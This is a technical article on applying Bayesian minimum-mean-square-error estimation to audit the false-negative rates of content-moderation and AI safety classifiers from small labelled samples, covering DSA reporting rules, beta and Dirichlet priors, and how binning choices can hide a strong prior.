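# Bayesian error estimation for auditing safety classifiers from small labelled samples

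## What a false-negative audit measures and why few labels make it hard

Bayesian error estimation is a statistical method for estimating how often a classifier is wrong when few correctly labelled examples are available. It combines those labels with a probability distribution that represents what the analyst already had reason to believe. A safety classifier is an automated filter that either flags an item, such as a social media post or a question to a chatbot, as harmful or allows it. Its most important error is a miss, which means allowing a harmful item. Measuring how often misses happen requires people to read and judge items, which is expensive to do carefully. An audit may have a thousand labels, and most of them will be for harmless items.

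Anthropic runs classifiers of this kind on Claude Fable 5, a language model that can outperform experts on some complex biology tasks. When the biology classifier fires, the system re-routes the user's request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Facebook's automated moderation similarly identifies posts that break the platform's rules so that the platform can remove or restrict them. In both cases a written policy defines what counts as harmful, and an audit uses that definition.

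### The threshold and the four outcomes

A classifier typically computes a score for each item and flags those at or above a threshold chosen by its operator. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also stops more harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted the many false alarms because it thought misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it replaced the classifier with a retrained one and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can make a classifier better at separating harmful items from harmless ones, so false alarms can fall without misses rising, although misses might still rise. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no false-negative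 rate alongside the 85% figure. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, again accepting that some benign uses would be blocked.

Each item ends up in one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flagged it. Here are invented counts for 100,000 posts:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 (caught) | 500 (misses) | 1,000 |
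| Harmless | 125 (false alarms) | 98,875 | 99,000 |
| Total | 625 | 99,375 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier allows:

FNR = misses / (misses + caught) = 500 / 1,000 = 50%.

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, so it equals one minus the FNR. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which here is 500 of 625, or 80%.

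Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 99.4% in this table, although the classifier missed half of the harmful posts. A classifier that flagged nothing would still be 99% accurate. Catching half of the harmful posts instead of none raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so accuracy is nearly useless as a measure of misses when harm is rare. The false omission rate, the share of allowed posts that are harmful, is easy to mistake for the FNR. Here it is about 0.5% (500 of 99,375 posts), while the FNR is 50%, about a hundred times larger.

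Accuracy and precision also change with prevalence, even when the classifier stays the same. For their benchmark *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models (safety classifiers for language models), measuring FNR as defined above on 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe. With that share of unsafe items, the classifier in the table would have an accuracy of about 71% and a precision above 99%. Its FNR would stay at 50%, provided that the harmful items were of the same kind. A classifier's FNR depends on its threshold and on the particular stream of items it receives. Wu and colleagues drew their unsafe prompts from a collection built around ten attack strategies, and a classifier's FNR on such prompts may be far from its FNR on the harmful requests that ordinary users send.

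### Who asks for the number

Article 15(1)(e) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out the duties of online platforms, requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language. Micro and small enterprises below that user threshold are exempt.

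The article does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, objected that literal accuracy is unsuitable when one class is much larger than the other, and that the law does not specify which data or whose judgement the figure should rest on. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) partly addressed these objections with templates that have separate rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. It also requires providers to describe how they calculated the figures. A provider that reports recall also discloses its FNR, which is one minus recall. The regulation also gives "miss rate or false negative rate" as an example of an indicator that providers may describe in free text.

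The templates apply to data from 1 July 2025 onward. Very large platforms report every six months and other providers report once a year, all within two months of the end of the reporting period. The first reports were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures from eight large platforms, which show that the invented table above is quite realistic. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, which means an FNR of 48%. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for the moderation of user content and a recall of 0.0015. Taken at face value, that recall means the system misses nearly everything it should catch,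 but it may equally reflect an unusual choice of what to count. X reported a recall of 0.99. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the platforms, because each chose its own method. Outside audits can also differ sharply from self-reports. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, put the recall of Bluesky's default moderation at 0.222.

The template has cells for the value and its context, but none for the number of labels used to estimate the value or for a margin of error. It also specifies recall "for automatically removed content", though recall can't be computed from removed content alone. Measuring it means finding violations among the items left up, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*.

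Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that a platform cannot replace labelling with records it already has, because counts of removals and appeals show what a system did, and it takes human judgement to establish whether the system was right. Davy also holds that the DSA's basic reports are largely limited to such counts. That gives too little credit to the recall row in the current template, but the point about judgement stands. Agarwal and colleagues show that records can still give a lower bound on the FNR, since every post that a platform left up and later removed after a confirmed user report is a known miss. In their illustration, a platform makes a million removals and later confirms 140,000 reports. Even if every removal was correct, the FNR is then at least 140,000 / 1,140,000, or about 12%. The bound holds only if the million covers every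 route by which the platform removes such content, and if the confirmed reports are genuine misses. The records don't include harmful posts that nobody reported, so the FNR could be 12% or 80%.

### From a thousand labels to ten

So the auditor needs labels, and the simplest plan is to draw items at random from everything the classifier saw. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 random items contain about ten harmful ones. The exact number is itself a matter of luck and will usually fall somewhere between 4 and 17. A prevalence of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption for a large platform. Less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram was removed for policy violations in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. (Removals are only a rough guide to prevalence, because they include mistakes and leave out misses.)

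The other 990 labels are not wasted, since they help to pin down the prevalence and the rate of false alarms. They carry no direct information about the FNR, however, which is a proportion among harmful items only. Write m for the number of harmful items labelled and k for the number of them that the classifier missed. If the harmful items are a random draw, the probability of k misses is

P(k) = C(m, k) × FNR^k × (1 − FNR)^(m − k),

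where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. The harmless items appear nowhere in this expression. They can inform the FNR only through some further assumption that ties the two groups together.

Auditing precision takes far fewer labels than auditing the false-negative rate. In the table above, four out of five flagged posts are harmful, and every label on a flagged post counts towards the precision estimate. Misses are found among the allowed posts, where about one in 200 is harmful. This probably helps explain why platforms typically report precision as their quality figure. Estimating misses separately for each language is harder still. If 1,000 labels are spread evenly over the EU's 24 official languages, each language gets about 42, with less than one harmful item on average. The TRACE benchmark has over 1,100 unsafe prompts. An auditor who wanted that many harmful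 items from random traffic at 1% prevalence would have to label more than 110,000 items.

With m and k in hand, the obvious estimate of the FNR is the counting estimator, k/m. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated audits, is

√(FNR × (1 − FNR) / m).

The auditor does not know the FNR, so uses k/m in its place. Two misses in ten harmful items give an estimate of 20% with a standard error of 12.6 percentage points. The usual rough interval of two standard errors either side runs from −5% to 45%. A negative rate is impossible, which is a sign that the approximation fails here. The standard error shrinks with the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many harmful items, and therefore four times as many labels.

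The formula does even worse when the audit finds zero misses in ten. Both the estimate and its estimated standard error are then 0, as if ten items had proved the classifier perfect. The probability of this result is (1 − FNR)^10, so a classifier with an FNR of 5% would produce it in 60% of such audits, one with an FNR of 10% in 35%, and one with an FNR of 20% in about one in nine. The probability falls to one in twenty at an FNR of 26%, which is why the standard 95% upper confidence limit after zero misses in ten is 26%. The result all but rules out a classifier that misses half of the harmful items, but it cannot distinguish an excellent classifier from one that misses a tenth or even a fifth of them.

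### Prior and posterior

An auditor usually knows something before seeing such a sample, perhaps from an audit of last year's version or from benchmark results. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity before the new data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each possible value by the probability of the observed data given that value, then rescales the results so that they total one. This gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data.

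The beta distribution is a convenient prior for a proportion such as the FNR. With parameters a and b, its density at a value x between 0 and 1 is proportional to x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1). After k misses among m harmful items, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + m − k. The prior parameters therefore act like counts of imaginary data, with a as the number of misses and b as the number of catches. Their sum, A = a + b, is the prior weight, the number of imaginary harmful items to which the prior is equivalent.

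Suppose that earlier versions of a classifier missed about a fifth of harmful items, and that the auditor expresses this as a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 8. The prior mean is 20% and the prior weight is 10. The new audit finds no misses in ten. The posterior has parameters 2 and 18, and its mean is

(a + k) / (A + m) = 2 / 20 = 10%.

The posterior mean of 10% lies halfway between the prior mean of 20% and the counting estimate of 0%, because the ten imaginary items and the ten real ones carry equal weight. The posterior also puts 95% probability on an FNR below about 23%. This is a far more sensible account of what ten items can show than an estimate of zero alone. The Bayesian minimum-mean-square-error estimator likewise uses the posterior mean of the classifier's true error as its estimate.

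Half of the evidence behind that 10% comes from the prior rather than from labelled items, and the calculation works the same way when the prior is wrong. A more confident auditor might set a = 1 and b = 99, which gives a prior mean of 1% and a weight of 100. If the classifier then misses five of the ten harmful items, the posterior mean is only 6/110, or 5.5%, although the observed miss rate is 50%. With the milder prior, the same audit gives 35%. The choice of prior is also not always disinterested. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the organisation under audit often controls settings such as the sample size, and has reason to prefer those that keep problems hidden. The prior is another such setting. Can prior knowledge replace some of the labels that an auditor cannot afford, and how much can it distort the estimate when it is wrong?

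## How the Bayesian minimum-mean-square-error estimator works

Lori Dalton and Edward Dougherty introduced the Bayesian error estimator (BEE) in 2011 to deal with a similar shortage of labels in cancer research. Dalton's *Analysis and Optimization of Classifier Error Estimator Performance* (2012) develops the theory at length.

### Small samples in cancer research

Many cancer researchers were training classifiers to distinguish kinds or stages of tumour by the activity of thousands of genes, but they had few patients. Dalton lists 14 such studies, with between 12 and 46 cases each. Setting some cases aside for testing would have left too few to train a decent classifier, so all 14 studies used the same cases for training and testing, through cross-validation. This method leaves out part of the data, trains a substitute classifier on the rest, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until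 every case has been tested. More than half of the studies used leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out a single case each time.

With small samples, leave-one-out error estimates can be almost worthless. Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, describe an experiment on data from 295 breast cancer patients. Each run drew 50 patients at random, trained a classifier on them and estimated its error by leave-one-out. The other 245 patients formed a test set large enough to approximate the true error. Over 10,000 runs, the estimates varied widely and had almost no relation to the true errors, so a low estimate did not indicate a good classifier.

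A mathematical guarantee might still limit the damage. Statisticians have derived bounds that hold for every possible distribution of the data. They usually concern the root-mean-square error (RMS), the square root of the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. One of them applies to leave-one-out with a histogram classifier, which sorts items into cells and gives each cell the majority label of its training items. With n labelled items,

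RMS ≤ √( (1 + 6/e) / n + 6 / √(π(n − 1)) ).

At n = 200 the bound is 0.506. This guarantee is useless, because someone who ignored the data and always answered "50%" could never be off by more than 0.5.

Dougherty and Dalton conclude that a small-sample error estimate has no scientific content unless the researcher assumes something about the distribution of the data. Dalton adds that methods like leave-one-out only appear to be free of assumptions. Leave-one-out tends to be accurate when the classes are easy to separate, so a researcher who relies on it with little data is tacitly assuming that they are. If assumptions are unavoidable, the researcher may as well state them and use them.

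### From a prior to a posterior

An auditor can place a prior directly on the FNR, like the beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 8. Other researchers had done this for overall error rates, and Dalton asks how anyone would choose a sensible prior for such a quantity. An error rate results from a classifier, which the auditor has, and from a feature-label distribution, which the auditor doesn't know. The feature-label distribution is the joint distribution of items and their true labels. Dalton puts the prior there, and the uncertainty about the error rate follows from it. (Two papers from the 1960s had already derived Bayesian error estimators for bell-shaped data, but without examining how well they performed.)

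The uncertainty class is the set of feature-label distributions that the auditor considers possible. Each member has a parameter θ = (c, θ₀, θ₁), where c is the probability that an item is harmless, so 1 − c is the prevalence of harmful items. θ₀ describes the distribution of harmless items and θ₁ that of harmful ones. In a simple case, θ₁ might list the share of harmful items in each of several classifier-score bands.

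Once θ is known, the error rate is a matter of calculation:

ε = c × ε₀ + (1 − c) × ε₁.

The term ε₀ is the probability that the classifier flags a harmless item, and it depends only on θ₀. The term ε₁ is the FNR, and it depends only on θ₁. For the invented platform with 100,000 posts, the formula gives 0.99 × (125 / 99,000) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.625%, or 625 wrong decisions.

The auditor places a prior π(θ) over the uncertainty class and updates it on the labelled sample S by Bayes' rule. Dalton assumes that c, θ₀ and θ₁ are independent before the data come in. They then stay independent afterwards, and the posterior π* has three separate factors. If m of the n labelled items are harmful,

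π*(c) ∝ π(c) × c^(n − m) × (1 − c)^m,

π*(θ₀) ∝ π(θ₀) × f(harmless items in S | θ₀),

π*(θ₁) ∝ π(θ₁) × f(harmful items in S | θ₁),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and f is the probability (or density) of the items.

Only the factor for θ₁ affects the FNR, so under the independence assumption the harmless items again carry no information about it. This assumption is largely a convenience, and Dalton acknowledges that it rules out models in which the two classes share an unknown quantity. In *On optimal Bayesian classification and risk estimation under multiple classes*, Dalton and Yousefi (2015) later derived results for models in which both classes have the same unknown spread, where harmless items do help to estimate the FNR.

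The factor for c is correct when the auditor draws items at random and leaves the number of harmful ones to chance. If the auditor instead decides beforehand how many items of each class to include, those counts give no information about prevalence, and the posterior for c is the same as the prior, as Dalton and Yousefi point out.

### The estimate and its expected error

The auditor now has a whole distribution of possible error rates and wants to report a single number, a. The minimum-mean-square-error criterion selects the number with the smallest expected squared distance from the true error, given the sample. Write ε̂ for the posterior mean of the true error, E[ε | S]. For any a,

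E[(ε − a)² | S] = E[(ε − ε̂)² | S] + 2(ε̂ − a) × E[ε − ε̂ | S] + (ε̂ − a)².

The middle term is zero because the true error's deviations from its own mean average to zero. The first term doesn't depend on a, and the last term is zero when a = ε̂ and positive otherwise. The best number to report is therefore the posterior mean, which is the BEE.

Because the three parts of θ are independent, the estimate splits in the same way as the error itself:

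ε̂ = E[c | S] × ε̂₀ + (1 − E[c | S]) × ε̂₁,

where ε̂₀ and ε̂₁ are the posterior means of the two class errors. Dalton and Yousefi give these terms a helpful second reading. Given the sample, ε̂₁ is the probability that the classifier would allow the next harmful item to come along. Dalton derived exact formulas for data sorted into cells and, with linear classifiers, for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data. In other models a computer can draw many values of θ from the posterior, calculate the classifier's error under each one, and average the results.

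The same equation also tells the auditor how accurate the estimate is likely to be. With a = ε̂, only the first term is left, and it is the posterior variance of the true error. Dalton calls this the sample-conditioned mean-square error (MSE). For any other estimate a, whatever method produced it,

MSE(a | S) = MSE(ε̂ | S) + (ε̂ − a)².

The argument works equally well for the FNR alone. In the audit that found no misses in ten harmful items, with the prior a = 2 and b = 8, the posterior mean is 10% and the posterior standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, which is the sample-conditioned RMS of the BEE. The counting estimate of 0% is ten points from the posterior mean, so its RMS is √(6.5² + 10²), or 12 points. This is more credible than the standard error of zero that the usual formula gives for the same data.

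The sample-conditioned MSE measures the expected error for the sample that the auditor drew. Classical analysis has no counterpart because it averages over all the samples that the auditor might have drawn. The weakness of the sample-conditioned MSE is that it assumes the prior is correct. By construction, it can never rank another estimate above the BEE. For example, with the overconfident prior of a = 1 and b = 99, five misses in ten give an estimate of 5.5% with a sample-conditioned RMS of only 2.2 points.

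### What "optimal" and "unbiased" mean

Dalton describes the BEE as optimal and unbiased. Both properties hold on average over the prior, but they are not guaranteed for the particular distribution the auditor faces.

The beta prior with a = 2 and b = 8 is simple enough to check this by hand. With ten harmful items and k misses, the BEE is (2 + k) / 20. If the true FNR is p, the expected number of misses is 10p, so the average estimate over many audits is 10% + p/2. The table compares the BEE with the counting estimator for three values of the true FNR and for the prior as a whole.

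| True FNR | Average BEE | RMS of BEE (points) | RMS of counting estimator (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 35% | 17.0 | 15.8 |
| All values, weighted by the prior | 20% | 8.5 | 12.1 |

"Optimal" means that no estimator can have an RMS below 8.5 points in the last row. "Unbiased" means that the average estimate in that row, 20%, equals the average true FNR. For a particular classifier, the BEE is usually biased because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. This makes a good classifier look worse than it is and a bad one look better. The counting estimator is unbiased at every value of the FNR, but its estimates vary more. In this example, the BEE has the lower RMS when the true FNR is between about 6.5% and 47%. That range holds 86% of the prior probability, so the BEE will probably have the lower RMS if the prior is sound.

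Zollanvari and Dougherty (2013), in *Moments and Root-Mean-Square Error of the Bayesian MMSE Estimator of Classification Error*, distinguish three easily confused kinds of MSE. The MSE given the sample is the posterior variance, which an auditor can calculate. The MSE given one feature-label distribution corresponds to a single row of the table, and an auditor can't tell which row applies without knowing the true FNR. The MSE averaged over both samples and distributions corresponds to the last row. When a paper reports that the BEE outperforms another method, the meaning of that result depends on which MSE was measured.

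Dalton's simulations with flat priors show the same pull towards the middle, and Dalton calls very small true errors "a clear weakness" of the method. Suppose all harmless items fall into one cell and all harmful items into another, and the sample contains five of each. The trained classifier is perfect, and leave-one-out correctly estimates its error as zero. The BEE with flat priors on the two cells estimates the error as one in seven, or 14%, because it allows for distributions in which the classes share cells but the sample happened to separate them. This matters for safety classifiers because operators hope for a low FNR. A prior that favours low error rates reduces the problem, but the auditor has to justify it.

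Dalton proved that in both the cell-based and the Gaussian models the BEE converges to the true error as the number of labelled items from each class grows, provided that the true distribution belongs to the uncertainty class and the prior doesn't rule out distributions near it. This is reassuring for large audits, but it gives little assurance for an audit with only ten harmful items.

### Simulations with the correct prior

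Dalton tested the estimator in simulations, where the true error is known exactly. In each round, Dalton drew a feature-label distribution at random from a prior. One class tended to fall into the low-numbered cells and the other into the high-numbered ones, and the two were equally common. Dalton then drew a small sample, trained a histogram classifier on it, and compared the classifier's true error with the leave-one-out estimate and the BEE. The simulations used 1,000 samples from each of 10,000 distributions, or ten million in total. At the sample sizes used, the average true error was 25%.

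| Setting | RMS of leave-one-out | RMS of BEE | Distribution-free bound for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cells, 16 labelled items | 0.151 | 0.070 | 1.04 |
| 16 cells, 30 labelled items | 0.110 | 0.052 | 0.86 |

The BEE's RMS was less than half that of leave-one-out in both settings, and it was also steadier. With 16 cells, the BEE's sample-conditioned RMS was close to 0.05 for most samples, while leave-one-out's was often much higher and reached about 0.2.

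The BEE achieved these impressive margins using the correct prior, the one from which the simulation drew its distributions, which no auditor would have. The prior was also strong. It was equivalent to eight imaginary items per class in the first setting, where the sample held about eight real ones per class, and to 16 in the second, where the sample held about 15. The BEE thus had roughly twice as much information as leave-one-out, all of it accurate. The comparison shows how valuable correct prior knowledge is when labels are few, but not how much an auditor with a merely plausible prior would gain.

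Another set of simulations, with Gaussian data and 60 labelled items, shows the prior's contribution more clearly. With one feature and a loose prior, the BEE had an RMS of 0.038, against 0.058 for cross-validation. With a much tighter prior, also correct, the BEE's RMS fell to 0.024, while cross-validation's barely changed, at 0.055.

Dalton also compared the BEE with the holdout method, which trains the classifier on part of the sample and counts its errors on the rest. With eight cells and 16 items, the BEE was more accurate for every size of test set that Dalton tried. Training on all 16 items also produced a better classifier than training on some of them. The theory points the same way. In the cell-based model, the BEE satisfies

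RMS ≤ 1 / √(4n),

where n is the size of the whole sample. This requires that the prior on c is worth no more imaginary items of either class than the prior on that class's cells. The holdout estimator satisfies RMS ≤ 1 / √(4t), where t counts only the items in the test set. Since t is smaller than n whenever some items go to training, the BEE has the better bound.

### Auditing a finished classifier

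In a safety audit, unlike in this setting, the operator has finished the classifier before the audit begins, and nobody will use the audit labels to train it. The derivation of the BEE still holds, because it only requires that the auditor can work out the classifier's decisions. The auditor can also use only the class-1 term, ε̂₁, which is the estimate of the FNR, so the calculation doesn't need the prevalence.

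However, the advantage over holdout disappears in an audit, because every label is test data, so t equals n and the two bounds are equal. The holdout bound is now arguably better, since it applies to every distribution, whereas the BEE bound is an average under the assumed prior. Any remaining advantage of the BEE comes from the information in the prior.

This also partly weakens Dougherty and Dalton's case against distribution-free methods. They were criticising error estimates made from training data, where 200 items guarantee an RMS of no more than 0.506. With 200 randomly drawn test items, the holdout bound is 0.035, so an auditor can estimate overall error reasonably well without a prior. The FNR is harder to estimate only because harmful items are rare. With ten of them, the bound is 1 / √40, or about 16 percentage points, which is large enough that a prior can help.

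The bound of 1 / √(4n) itself is easy to misuse in an audit, because it covers the overall error and not the FNR. With 1,000 labels it comes to 1.6 percentage points, which sounds precise. For the FNR in the cell-based model, Dalton's posterior variance is

ε̂₁ × (1 − ε̂₁) / (m + A + 1),

where m is the number of harmful items labelled and A is the prior weight. With ten harmful items and a prior weight of ten, the RMS can be as high as 11 points, even if the audit also includes 990 harmless items.

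Dalton's formula for the sample-conditioned MSE of the overall error shows how the uncertainty about misses gets lost:

MSE(ε̂ | S) = Var(c) × (ε̂₀ − ε̂₁)² + E[c²] × Var(ε₀) + E[(1 − c)²] × Var(ε₁),

with every mean and variance taken over the posterior. At a prevalence of 1%, the weight on the variance of the FNR is about 0.0001. An uncertainty of 6.5 points in the FNR then adds an uncertainty of less than a tenth of a point to the overall error. An auditor could truthfully report a very accurate estimate of overall error while knowing little about how many harmful items get through.

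### When misses cost more than false alarms

Overall error counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators of safety classifiers would accept. Dalton and Yousefi generalised the BEE to unequal costs and to more than two classes, and they call the result a Bayesian risk estimator. It is the posterior mean of the expected cost per item. With two classes and no cost for correct decisions, it is

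R̂ = L_FA × E[c | S] × ε̂₀ + L_miss × (1 − E[c | S]) × ε̂₁,

where L_FA is the cost of a false alarm and L_miss the cost of a miss. Setting both costs to one gives back the BEE for overall error.

Suppose the operator of the invented platform considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At the rates in the table of 100,000 posts, false alarms then contribute 0.00125 to the expected loss per post and misses contribute 0.5. Misses make up more than 99% of the total, so an auditor can't estimate this risk well without estimating the FNR well. The ratio has to come from a judgement about harm, like the one Anthropic made when it accepted many false alarms in biology.

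A risk estimate still can't replace the FNR, because risk depends on prevalence. With L_FA = 0 and L_miss = 1, the risk is the expected share of all posts that are misses, which is about 0.5% in this example even though the FNR is 50%. L_FA and L_miss also weight only the classifier's mistakes, not the auditor's errors in estimating the risk. The estimator penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, but a cautious auditor may well consider underestimates worse.

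### Related work on safety classifiers

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no published use of the BEE on a safety classifier, so an auditor would apparently have to rely on theory, simulations and some experience with gene-expression data. *Robust Importance Sampling for Error Estimation* (2021) extends the method to transfer learning, in which data from a related task supplement scarce data from the target task. An auditor with many labels from last year's traffic and few from this year's is in a similar position.

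The most closely related Bayesian method we found comes from research on self-driving vehicles. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), an assessor counts a classifier's false positives and false negatives and uses them to update a prior, aiming for a statement such as 90% confidence that accuracy exceeds 0.999. The assessor also considers a set of priors and takes the least favourable result. This is more cautious than the BEE, which averages under a single prior.

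Work on safety classifiers tends to rely on counts. *SALLIE* (2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make a language model break its rules or its user's instructions. Its developers chose thresholds on validation data to minimise the FNR while keeping the false-positive rate below 0.1%, then computed the FNR on separate test sets with the counting estimator. Where a test showed no errors, they reported Clopper–Pearson bounds, which use the same binomial calculation that gives an upper limit of 26% after zero misses in ten. Wei and colleagues estimated the recall of moderation on part of Reddit by stratified sampling, which divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. Their method tries to get more from a limited number of labels by choosing which items to label, without using a prior on the feature-label distribution.

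## Estimating the false-negative rate from flagged and allowed counts

An auditor can calculate a Bayesian estimate of the FNR by hand from the number of harmful items the audit labelled and the number of those the classifier allowed. This is the simplest case of the discrete model that Dalton uses, with only two bins, flagged and allowed.

### Two bins

Let q be the probability that a harmful item falls into the allowed bin. With two bins, q is the FNR itself, so the auditor can give it a beta prior and update it as before. If the prior is worth A imaginary harmful items, a of them misses, the estimate after k misses in m real ones is

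p = (k + a) / (m + A) = m / (m + A) × (k / m) + A / (m + A) × (a / A).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the counting estimate, k/m, and the prior mean, a/A. The weights are proportional to the numbers of real and imaginary items.

The posterior variance already given for the cell-based model follows from the posterior mean of q², which is the probability that the classifier would allow both of the next two harmful items. It allows the first with probability p. That miss then joins the counts, so it allows the second with probability (k + a + 1) / (m + A + 1). Multiplying the two probabilities gives Dalton's formula for the mean of q², and subtracting p² gives the posterior variance:

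p × (k + a + 1) / (m + A + 1) − p² = p × (1 − p) / (m + A + 1).

Suppose an audit has 50 harmful items and the classifier missed two of them. (At 1% prevalence, finding 50 takes about 5,000 random labels.) The counting estimator gives 4%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A uniform prior, which treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, is the beta distribution Beta(1, 1), so a = 1 and A = 2. With this prior, the estimate is 3/52, or 5.8%, and the variance is 0.058 × 0.942 / 53, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The prior raises the estimate noticeably because it adds two imaginary items, one of them a miss, and the audit found only two real misses.

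For comparison, Dougherty and Dalton quote a holdout bound of 7.1 points for 50 items. It is larger because it also covers classifiers that miss half of all harmful items, the rate at which the counts vary most.

If the same audit finds no misses, the posterior is Beta(1, 51), which gives an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The probability that the FNR is at most x is 1 − (1 − x)^51. This equals 0.95 at x = 5.7%, so under the uniform prior, the FNR is below 5.7% with 95% probability.

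### Why more bins add nothing by themselves

Sorting harmful items into only two bins, flagged and allowed, loses a lot of detail. A classifier that scores items from 0 to 1 might give one missed post 0.49, just under its threshold, and another 0.02. An auditor might hope to learn more by using 16 score bands instead.

Dalton's model allows this. Write q_j for the share of harmful items that fall into bin j. The usual prior for a set of such shares is the Dirichlet distribution, a generalisation of the beta distribution to more than two bins. Its density is proportional to the product of the terms q_j^(α_j − 1), and α_j acts as a number of imaginary harmful items in bin j. If the audit finds V_j real harmful items in bin j, the estimated FNR is the sum, over the allowed bins only, of

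(V_j + α_j) / (m + A),

where A is the sum of all the α_j. Every term has the same denominator, so the auditor can simply add the numerators. The V_j in the allowed bins add up to k, the number of misses. Calling the sum of the α_j in those bins a, the estimate is (k + a) / (m + A) again.

The whole posterior is the same as with two bins. One way to draw from a Dirichlet distribution is to draw an independent gamma variable (a type of positive random number) with shape parameter α_j for each bin, then divide each variable by their total. A sum of such variables is also a gamma variable, so merging the allowed bins into one bin and the flagged bins into another leaves a Dirichlet distribution with two bins, which is a beta distribution. The posterior for the FNR therefore depends on the real data only through k and m, so it is the same whether a missed post scored 0.49 or 0.02.

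The bins mattered in Dalton's setting because the counts in each bin also determined how the classifier would treat that bin. In an audit, scores can help only if the auditor assumes a link between the bins, such as a smooth relation between an item's score and its probability of being harmful.

### The prior hidden in the bins

Extra bins add no information, but they can add a strong prior without the auditor noticing. A uniform prior over b bins sets every α_j to 1, which amounts to adding one imaginary harmful item to each bin. With 16 bins, eight of them allowed, this adds eight imaginary misses and eight imaginary catches, so the prior on the false-negative rate (FNR) is Beta(8, 8). That prior puts 95% probability on an FNR between 27% and 73%, and only about 0.003% on an FNR below 10%.

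Suppose the classifier catches all 20 harmful items in an audit. With a uniform prior, the estimated false-negative rate is 1/22, or 4.5%, for two bins and 8/36, or 22%, for 16 bins. Two auditors with the same classifier and data could therefore both truthfully report using a uniform prior and still get different estimates. To bring the estimate down to 5%, the auditor using 16 bins would need 144 harmful items without a miss, while the auditor using two bins would need 18.

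The table shows how the result changes with the number of imaginary items per bin. As before, there are 16 bins, eight of them allowed, and no misses in 20.

| Imaginary items per bin | Implied prior on the FNR | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(8, 8) | 22.2% | 34% |
| 1/2 | Beta(4, 4) | 14.3% | 26% |
| 1/8 | Beta(1, 1) | 4.5% | 13% |
| 1/16 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 2.4% | 9% |

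The Jeffreys prior, a common default for people who want the data to dominate, assigns half an item to each bin. It still depends on how finely the auditor divides the scores, since it gives Beta(1/2, 1/2) with two bins but Beta(4, 4) with 16.

Uneven bins can also lower the estimate. An operator who wanted a low figure could put all allowed items in one bin and divide the flagged ones into 15. A uniform prior over these 16 bins implies a Beta(1, 15) prior for the FNR, with a mean of about 6%. If the classifier misses five of 20 harmful items, the estimate is 6/36, or 17%, compared with 27% for two bins and 25% for simple counting.

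Hidden priors of this kind probably explain much of the pull towards the middle in Dalton's simulations with flat priors. In the runs with 16 bins and 20 items, each class had about ten real items, and the prior added 16 imaginary ones.

Some priors over several cells barely distort the estimates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a uniform Dirichlet prior over four cells: caught, missed, false alarm and correctly allowed. Only the caught and missed cells contain harmful items, so the implied prior on the FNR is uniform. The implied prior on prevalence is Beta(2, 2), whose mean of 50% is a poor match for content moderation, but it has little effect in a large sample. With ten harmful items among 1,000, it moves the estimated prevalence from 1% to 1.2%.

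To fix this, the auditor first chooses a and A for the FNR, then divides the a imaginary misses among the allowed bins and the remaining A − a imaginary catches among the flagged bins. The estimate is then the same for any number of bins as it is for two.

### Is it wrong to put a prior on the error itself?

Dalton objects to placing a prior directly on the error rate, partly because such a prior is difficult to choose. Dalton also argues that the feature-label distribution is the more fundamental unknown, and that a posterior over that distribution uses all the information in the sample instead of just the number of mistakes.

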